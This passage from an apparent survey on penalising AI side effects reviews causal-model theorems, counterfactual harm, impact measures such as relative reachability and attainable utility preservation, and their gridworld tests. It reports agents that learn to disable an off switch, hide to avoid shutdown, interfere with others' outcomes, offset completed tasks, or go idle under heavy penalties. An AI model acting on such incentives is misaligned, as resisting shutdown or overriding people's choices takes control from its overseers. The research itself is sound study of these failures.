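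Later systems have tried to reduce the overseer's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot training, notes that most methods still need a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. It gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps human takeover as a backup. It also describes an earlier method that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. The robot is then penalised when a person judges that something is about to go wrong, so it can learn from a near miss.

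### What an agent must know when conditions change

Suppose a warning lamp beside the bridge lights up in frost. In training, a van that avoids the bridge whenever the lamp is lit receives the same penalties as a van that avoids the bridge in frost. Then the bulb fails, and the first van drives onto the ice. A larger penalty in training would have made no difference, because both policies would still have had the same return.

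Richens and Everitt prove how much an agent has to know to cope with changes like this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone, as when the bulb fails but frost still makes ice. They consider an agent that makes one decision and has a good policy for each of a large set of interventions. They assume the best decision depends on the environment and the decision doesn't alter the environment.

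For almost all such environments, if the policies are all optimal, they and the reward function together determine the whole causal network upstream of the reward, both its arrows and its probabilities. If the policies are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate network, which may lack some weak causal links. When the policies fall only slightly short of optimal, the errors in this network grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, a good approximate network is enough to find nearly optimal policies.

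The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose taking the bridge adds 3 to the van's reward and a crash subtracts 30, so the van should avoid the bridge when the risk of a crash exceeds 0.1. Suppose also that the bridge ices over on one frosty night in five, and that every van crossing ice crashes. An experimenter asks what the van would do if nights were frosty with probability q. It switches to the lake road at q = 0.5, where the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The experimenter, who knows only the rewards and the switching point, can divide 0.1 by 0.5 to recover the 0.2. An agent that switches at the right point therefore has this causal fact encoded in its policy.

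With an outcome penalty, the network upstream of the reward includes the causes of the penalised outcome. An agent that keeps avoiding the outcome under all these interventions must therefore contain the causal model that the designer did not write. The theorem does not guarantee that a penalised agent will acquire such a model. If frost and the lamp always coincide in the training data, the agent may treat the wrong one as the cause and still get a perfect score. It may also ignore rare causes, because the theorem measures its average shortfall in return, and leaving out a crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 30 adds only 0.003 to that shortfall.

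The assumption that decisions don't alter the environment excludes most robots. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous car, which occupies a lane and so affects traffic and how other people drive. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their decisions alter the environment.

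A companion result concerns new goals instead of new conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in an environment it observes fully and whose rules stay the same. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to extract from its policy an estimate of the probability P of any transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

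√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate of the probabilities improves as the agent masters longer goals. No such estimate is possible for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal whatever the exact probabilities are.

This mostly favours outcome penalties, because a competent general agent already has much of the predictive knowledge it needs to avoid a newly named outcome. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's model to check the safety of its plans. Rare transitions are again the exception. For P = 0.0001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0015, fifteen times the probability itself. To bring the bound below P, the agent would have to handle goals with more than 22,000 subgoals. A particular agent may predict rare transitions more accurately than the bound guarantees, but we can't infer that from its competence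 alone.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A van can plan well from the probabilities of what follows each action without a model of whether frost lights the lamp or the lamp brings frost, but it needs that model once somebody interferes with the lamp.

Even a causal model has limits. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) finds that learned models carry over when the underlying mechanisms stay the same and the change is moderate. Alternatively, a planner can allow for changes it hasn't identified, as in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), where it tracks probabilities for which change has occurred as well as for the current state. A van that planned this way could allow for the possibility that an unlit lamp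 is broken.

### Two treatments with the same death rate

So far the difficulty has been getting the agent to learn what causes the penalised outcome. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that an agent can know these causes perfectly and still cause needless harm, because people also care about why an outcome occurred.

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A fifth of the patients die under either treatment, so a penalty of p per death subtracts 0.2p from both, and no value of p distinguishes them. But half of the patients that treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated. They say that doctors would systematically prefer treatment 1, which harms nobody.

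Their definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, here no treatment. The harm h is the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is how well off the person is. With survival worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1. Benefit is the same comparison in the other direction, and comes to 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is why an agent that maximises survival is indifferent between them. To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract λ · h from the utility, where λ sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to forgo an equal gain.

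Applied to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, this penalty favours lower doses. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cuts the expected harm by 90% but the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### How far the theorem counts against outcome penalties

The designer could simply make a death after treatment 2 cost more than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues accept that this works here, but they prove that no such fix works everywhere. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary outcome penalty does. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. For any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a policy can be optimal and strictly harmful, even if the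 agent retrains fully in the new conditions. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and preferences that the choice of action doesn't settle by itself. (A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated is excluded.)

Suppose new formulations swap the effects of the two treatments, so that treatment 1 kills and treatment 2 is harmless. The extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would then steer the agent towards treatment 1, which kills people who would have lived.

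This objection to outcome penalties is weaker than it first appears. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely the change is or how much harm it would do. The objection also matters only to a designer who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A vase owner who cares only whether the vase breaks loses nothing by penalising breakages. The remedy, λ · h, is also a penalty. In any one environment it is an ordinary function of context, action and outcome, so a designer could write it into the reward, but the same function can't be kept when the causes change.

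In practice, though, an outcome penalty applies whatever caused the outcome, so it can push an agent to interfere with risks that aren't its own. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and is penalised for variation in her return. It could make a trade that adds $10 for certain, but it never does, however strong or weak the penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, the assistant reduces or cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as though it had caused them. An assistant penalised for harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never lowers her expected return.

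### Can anyone measure counterfactual harm?

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that weighting harm above benefit can lead to choosing the deadlier of two options. A player has a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two results are independent, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have lived with probability 5/42. When harm counts twice as much as benefit, switching scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player keeps the first gun under this rule.

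They solve this by averaging over the chance in each gun before comparing, which makes switching worth 1/84. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions, again a sixth and a seventh of the population. Changing antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, and they think a preference for the status quo can make sense in that case. Whether treatment 2 should count as harmful may therefore depend on whether its deaths result from chance or from something about the patients.

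Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, test a rule that counts how many people are worse off and ignores by how much. They show that it can rank three options inconsistently. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking but removes the distinction between harming and failing to help.

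Koch, Imai and Strzalecki defend the distinction in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026). They prove that such preferences are consistent if they range over what would happen under every option, and that the apparent contradictions come from looking only at what actually happens. They also apply the roulette numbers to a courtroom example, in which cash bail lowers the overall rate of rearrest but causes some people to be rearrested who otherwise wouldn't be. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the state.

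Measuring harm is the harder problem, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A perfect trial of treatment 2 would show that 80% of patients recover with it and 50% without it. The harm could still be anywhere from 0, if everyone who dies with the treatment would also have died without it, to 0.2, if they would all have lived. Koch and colleagues identify which counterfactual utilities have an average that can be calculated from such data, and a penalty on harm to individuals is not one of them.

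In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a penalty at each step equal to β times the estimated probability that the chosen action leaves the person worse off than a reference action would. In their example, four patients choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm. To estimate the probability of harm, the designer must choose the reference action and assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations, because no amount of data on patients' outcomes can identify the right one.

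## Can a penalty cover side effects that nobody has listed?

A designer who has no list of bad outcomes can still penalise change itself, with the penalty β · d from the omelette example. In full, this is β · d(s; s′), where s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, and d is the deviation measure. A poor choice of baseline or deviation measure can make the agent cause trouble it would not have caused without the penalty.

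### A world in which the AI never came on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the idea for an AI so powerful that even a modest goal becomes dangerous. Such an AI could filter spam perfectly by shutting down the internet. Adding prohibitions to the goal is a poor defence, because the list has to grow with the AI's power. They propose the utility function

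U = u − μ · R

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact on the world, and μ plays the part of β. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of success can pay for an enormous impact.

One baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. Suppose the signal that starts the AI runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has a low impact if the future given that the signal gets through looks much like the future given that it is blocked.

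In every physical detail the two futures will differ, since any action moves some atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world coarsely, by variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their versions of R is

R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |

where V is one combination of values for all the variables, and the maximum is over all combinations. They want millions or billions of variables, so that the AI cannot gain much power without disturbing some of them. This is still a list, but nobody has to know which air pressure would be bad for Dhaka.

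Comparing probabilities also avoids penalising the AI for the effects of chance. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is large, but many other small things could have swung the result, and nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would push it, so each result is about as likely with the AI as without it.

But people build an AI to have some effect. A designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might produce no action, and the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. A useful range may not exist if the mere news that the AI had acted would change the world.

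Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to exempt the intended effect from the penalty, R. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact, and both AIs give it. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can look around and see each other working. Armstrong and Levinstein offered no experiments and acknowledged that they had not proved the scheme free of other loopholes.

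### The sushi and the rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into penalties that a simple learning agent can use. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes anything. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. But eating is irreversible, so the agent loses reward when the person eats, and it learns to take the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

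The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. After the rescue the vase is whole, but in the baseline it has broken, so the agent may be penalised on every remaining step. Since it has already collected the reward, it can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

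The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing for the last step only. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it. The change then becomes part of the baseline, so an agent that has taken the vase off the belt gains nothing by putting it back.

Looking back only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on its way to breaking. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating two futures in which the agent does nothing, one from the current state and one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues discount the simulated future, so with γ = 0.9 a vase that breaks two steps later counts for about 0.9², or 81%, of its full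 penalty.

But an agent should sometimes undo what it has done. In a 2020 post on baselines, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Krakovna describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. Once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. In her more serious example, a car accelerates towards its destination and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if it then does nothing. The rollouts penalise the car for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later, so it has no incentive to brake. In the inaction baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so braking avoids the penalty.

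| Baseline | The world used for comparison | The bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent began | To stop other people's changes, such as eating sushi |
| Inaction | As it would be if the agent had never acted | To undo the result of the task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | To leave delayed harm in place once it has paid for it |

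Krakovna's post proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent would earn reward at every step that the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this solves the problem. Many tasks have no finished state for which the agent could keep earning reward. Where one exists, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects in that state. An agent that earns reward for as long as the task stays done also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

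### One broken vase or two

The deviation measure has to turn the difference between two states into a number. Krakovna and colleagues base theirs on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[ γᵣᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over its policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there.

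The simplest measure built from this is unreachability, which is high when the agent can't easily get back to the baseline:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of just the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) · Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is the amount by which x is less reachable from the current state than from the baseline, or zero if x is no less reachable.

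Suppose a robot can move freely between two places and can break either of two vases from either place. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In the baseline both vases are whole, and with γᵣ = 1 all eight states are reachable. Once the robot breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only the two states in which both are broken, and the penalty is 6/8, or 0.75.

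| What the robot has done | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the other place | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken one vase | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broken both vases | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Unreachability is 1 in both of the last two cases, because the robot can't get back to two whole vases in either. With this measure and a fixed baseline, a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other. Krakovna and colleagues call this insensitivity to magnitude.

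When γᵣ is below 1, reversible changes also incur a small penalty. At γᵣ = 0.99, if every move or breakage takes one step, walking to the other place has an unreachability of 0.01 and a relative reachability penalty of about 0.005.

Relative reachability also depends on which options the agent has destroyed. Suppose the first of two vases would have broken by itself, but the robot saves it and breaks the second. Four states are reachable whether or not the robot does this, so a measure that only counted options would show no change. Relative reachability gives 0.25, because the two states in which only the first vase is broken can no longer be reached.

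The penalty grows with the damage, but far from proportionally. Each broken vase halves the number of states that can still be reached, so the penalty for k broken vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty is 0.999 for ten broken vases and barely higher for a hundred.

The penalty can fail on a task that needs irreversible changes, because each change reduces the penalty added by the next. Suppose a cook gets a reward of 10 for making an omelette and another 1.25 for taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. The penalty, weighted by β, is applied once, when the work is finished. If the omelette needs one egg, breaking it adds a penalty of 0.5β and breaking the vase adds 0.25β, so with any β between 5 and 20 the cook makes the omelette and leaves the vase intact. If the omelette needs five eggs, breaking them adds 0.969β in total and breaking the vase adds only 0.016β. Protecting the vase then requires a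 β above 80, but the cook stops making omelettes at about 11.4, even with the reward from the shortcut, so no value of β achieves both.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, because people care much more about keeping some states reachable than others. If the states with broken eggs and a whole vase had a large enough weight, the cook would spare the vase. They suggest learning the weights from human feedback, but the penalty would then depend on what people value as well as on change.

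### What the gridworld experiments showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure with tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0, and hid this score from the agent. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average score over the last 100 episodes.

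The experiments used the box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* as well as the sushi and vase environments. In the box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it.

| Environment | Score with no penalty | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
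|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | No interference with any baseline | Interference with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | Offsetting with the inaction baseline if γᵣ is below 1 | Offsetting with the inaction baseline in most versions |
| Box | 0 | Box in the corner with every baseline | Box kept out of the corner with every baseline |

With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is always at its maximum, so it doesn't influence the agent's choices. The same defect makes unreachability fail in the box environment. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, because even after moving the box back the agent ends up on the other side of it. Both therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route.

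Relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline passed all three tests. With the inaction baseline, it passed them only when γᵣ was 1 and the measure counted losses in reachability but not gains. This version doesn't penalise the agent for rescuing the vase, because the agent can take it off the belt and put it back, so there is no penalty to offset. A version that also counts gains does penalise the rescue, because a whole vase leaves more states within reach than a broken one.

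The three tests provide less varied evidence than they seem to. Only the box environment shows a penalty preventing a side effect that the agent would otherwise have caused every time. In its account of the first version of the work, the Future of Life Institute explains that the conveyor belt environment tests for bad incentives that penalties introduce, so an agent with no penalty should behave correctly there.

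A fourth environment has an off switch that ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables it. Krakovna and colleagues report results for the starting-state and inaction baselines only, because their method of calculating rollouts didn't work there. With the starting-state baseline, no version of the penalty led the agent to disable the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled it under the versions of relative reachability that count only losses, and under the corresponding version of attainable utility, a related measure based on goals. Under versions that also count gains, the agent left the switch alone, because a running agent can reach more states than one that is switched off, so staying on is penalised as a gain. But penalising gains also discourages changes that people would welcome.

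### A tuned weight and a perfect simulator

The experiments used the hidden score to select β. A designer normally couldn't do this, because the score depends on knowing which behaviour is right. A designer who could score every behaviour this way could penalise the bad ones directly. The results therefore show that some value of β works for each successful penalty, but not how to find it before the agent has caused any side effects.

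Lindner and colleagues point out that the usual procedure of starting with a large β and lowering it until the agent does its job can skip the right value, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. Their example of a chemical plant shows that there may be no right value. An AI runs the plant and is penalised in proportion to the mass of waste released. One reaction makes a small amount of waste, most of it toxic, and another makes a larger amount, all of it harmless. A high β leaves the plant idle, and a lower one gives the AI a reason to prefer the toxic reaction. The same penalty would discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if this had no cost.

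The agent was also given a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. Outside a gridworld, somebody has to predict how belts, diners and pedestrians behave without the agent, which takes a good deal of causal knowledge. The agent did estimate reachability from its own experience, by recording which states followed which.

Exact relative reachability also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of states. If the robot's world had twenty vases instead of two, it would have about two million states and more than four trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

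### When doing nothing causes a crash

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Suppose the car takes a bend too sharply and spills a passenger's coffee. In the baseline, the car leaves the road and the coffee spills anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill.

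They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task. Lindner and colleagues agree that an expert could write a safe default policy for a particular system, though this takes time and isn't always possible. They add that measuring from the start doesn't necessarily help, since an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

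Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after the action being evaluated. A robot that jumps can't prepare to land in the simulation, so it is penalised as if it would fall. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating what the agent would really do next, which requires a model of how the world responds to all of its actions.

They also describe chaotic surroundings, where even ordinary movement soon leads to a state quite unlike the baseline, so almost every action incurs a large penalty. The agent then does nothing, unless the designer lowers β so far that the penalty gives little protection against real harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Averaging over outside disturbances and comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, might solve this, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that did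 so.

The stepwise baseline is still in use despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions, for the same reasons Krakovna and colleagues gave. The baseline doesn't penalise the agent repeatedly for one action, and it doesn't penalise inaction.

### Why an ordinary reward cannot ask for a possibility

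Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that an ordinary reward function cannot in general make an agent keep its options open, so a designer can't rely on one to avoid baselines and rollouts. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the ability to return, whether or not it does. An ordinary reward function can't express this because it depends only on the state and the action, which don't determine what else the agent could have done.

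They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward function has the form

R(s, a, τ)

where τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. It could, for instance, subtract 1 whenever the agent enters a state from which it can't get back to the start.

In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can give the same penalties as a modal one. In the two-vase example, the designer works out that the start is unreachable from the six states with a broken vase and penalises those six. But if someone gives the robot a way of mending vases perfectly, the start becomes reachable from those states and the penalty is wrong. If a door starts locking behind the robot, it creates a new dead end that the reward function doesn't cover. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward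 function ranks policies the same way as the modal one in every environment, unless the modal one doesn't really depend on τ.

The theorem requires the two functions to agree on the ranking of all policies. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, an ordinary reward function is always enough. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They also object to writing the six penalties by hand, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. With a hundred vases, doors and cupboards, writing them would amount to modelling the causes.

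The theorem doesn't apply to the relative reachability penalty because, unlike an ordinary reward function, the penalty can change when the transitions do. The agent calculates the penalty from what it has learned about transitions, so the penalty's accuracy depends on how well the agent has learned what it can and can't undo.

### Learning what can be undone

Recent researchers have tried to estimate reversibility without enumerating every state. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, give the agent the reward

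r − λ · (1 − Φ(s, a))

where Φ(s, a) is an estimate of how likely the agent is to return to state s within a fixed number of steps after taking action a. After each action, the agent waits to see whether it comes back in time and adjusts the estimate. The method also has a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

In a small grid world with a cliff, the agent fell 99.8% less often than without the method, and its average return rose by 55%. But when Sorstkins and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that most of the gain came from the rollback, so the results provide little evidence about the penalty. The rollback puts the agent back on the cliff after a fall, which a simulator can do but few real systems can. The reversibility estimate also depends on how the agent usually behaves, because it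 measures whether the agent returned, not whether it could have. An agent that walks straight to its goal doesn't revisit the squares behind it, so reversible steps can look irreversible.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that learns a form of reachability from camera images. It estimates how many steps it takes to get from one situation to another, and the estimate can differ by direction. For example, falling through thin ice takes one step, but climbing out may be impossible. Training pushes the estimates up for random pairs of images and holds them down to about one step for consecutive images. No recorded episode shows an agent climbing out of the water, so nothing holds down the estimate for climbing out, and the planner learns that the fall is irreversible without anyone labelling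 it as a failure.

In one example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the route over the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls in and loses the whole 50-step episode. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a 20-step detour is better. On nine simulated tasks with irreversible outcomes, the planner had the highest average success rate of the methods compared. This work applies reachability to problems well beyond those where the states fit in a table, but they use it only to protect the agent's own goal, so a vase broken on the way counts only if it delays the agent.

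For language-model agents that act through software tools, researchers can record how reversible each tool's actions are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those whose effects the agent can only compensate for at some loss, and those that nothing can repair. *POLAR* (2026) gives tool calls a similar score, with 0 for a call that uses something up irreversibly or has effects outside the system. It checks the score while the agent runs and doesn't use it as a training reward. Both approaches need somebody to describe the tools, which is usually easier than listing everything that could go wrong with them.

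Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, do put a general penalty into training. They train language models on simulated tasks such as updating records, and compare the final state with the starting state. Their main reward is

matched changes / (required changes + U)

where U is the total size of all the changes that the task didn't call for. Suppose a task requires four changes. An agent that makes those four and no others scores 1. If it also alters one unrelated entry it scores 4/5, or 0.8, and if it deletes a record with sixteen entries it scores 4/20, or 0.2. An agent that does nothing scores 0, so the penalty can't make idleness the best policy, which is what happened when *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on a penalty with no reward for the outcome.

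Fei and colleagues list every wanted change instead of the bad ones, by running a reference solution and recording what it changed. This list distinguishes the eggs from the vase, and the method works because the simulator records the whole state. The starting-state baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere here unless something else changes the records. But U counts sixteen deleted log entries the same as sixteen deleted customer accounts. And because U is in the denominator, an agent that makes the four required changes and deletes a thousand unrelated entries still scores slightly higher than one that changes nothing.

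## Does preserving the ability to pursue other goals prevent side effects?

Relative reachability measures damage by the states an agent can no longer reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own.

Preserving an agent's ability to pursue other goals is meant to help when somebody will have to correct its reward function. If a badly specified reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, the designers can fix the reward function the same day, but the robot still can't do the job without the equipment. Nobody knows beforehand what the corrected reward function will be, but an agent that can still pursue many different goals can probably still pursue that one.

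### A penalty on losses and gains

The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never pursues. For each of them the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could expect from function i if it took action a in state s and did its best for that function afterwards. At each step its reward is

r − β · (1/n) · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

where r is the task reward and the sum runs over the auxiliary functions.

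Suppose the only auxiliary function rewards arranging flowers in a vase. Its value is 8 if the robot does nothing for a step and 2 if the robot walks through the vase. At β = 0.5, the penalty for walking through the vase is 0.5 × 6 = 3. An action that raised the value to 14 would incur the same penalty.

The 2019 version divides the sum by the total of the no-op values instead of by n. The robot then loses 0.5 × 6/8 = 0.375, and multiplying every auxiliary reward by a hundred doesn't change this loss.

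Penalising gains serves the same purpose here as in the off-switch test of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects to be shut down if it does nothing. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could hide somewhere in the factory without being penalised.

A penalty meant to preserve the ability to pursue other goals also makes the agent lose reward for improvements, such as mending a cracked vase. A designer can add a task reward for mending, which can outweigh the penalty, but this helps only with improvements that someone thought of in advance.

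### How a random goal can protect a vase

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. Such a reward function contains no information about vases, but it can still be used to detect that one has been broken.

The robot with two places and two vases has eight possible states. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of m states has an average reward of m/(m + 1). We assume the robot settles in the best state it can reach, and we ignore the time it takes to get there. With both vases whole, it can reach all eight states, so its average reward is 8/9, or 0.89, per step. With one vase broken it can reach four states and the average is 0.80, and with both broken it can reach two and the average is 0.67. Each breakage lowers the average, the second more than the first.

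A single random function has a 1/2 chance of missing the damage, because its value doesn't change if its best state is among the four that remain after the first breakage. Five independent functions all miss it with probability 1/32. Turner and colleagues found that five random functions were enough to protect a crate in one of their gridworlds. They infer that the values of different goals are correlated, so an action that is bad for one goal tends to be bad for many.

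In larger worlds, the penalty for one breakage can be tiny. With ten vases there are 2,048 states, and the first breakage lowers the average value by only 0.0005, because the best of 1,024 random states is almost as good as the best of 2,048. The designer would need a much larger β to protect that vase, but this would also increase the penalties for ordinary movement.

### What the gridworlds tested

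Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. Three resemble Krakovna and colleagues' tests with a box (here a crate), an off switch and a vase on a conveyor belt. The off switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. The fourth gridworld tests whether the agent avoids bumping into a person who paces back and forth, and the fifth tests whether it leaves a moving pallet alone.

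| Version of the method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full version, planning with a perfect model | None |
| Learned without a model | Off switch |
| Penalty on losses only | Off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Vase put back |
| Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline | Off switch, vase put back |

The model-free version fails because it compares only one action with one no-op. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent is still running, and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now but disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though continuing to do nothing would lead to shutdown and be worth almost nothing. The full version captures the whole difference by simulating nine steps of inaction after each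 choice, but it needs a model that predicts the shutdown.

These results are stronger evidence for using the stepwise baseline and penalising gains than for measuring the ability to pursue goals rather than to reach states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same two design choices. In their view, the practical advantage of their method is that it needs less computation, because the agent learns one value function for each auxiliary goal instead of comparing every pair of states.

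### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

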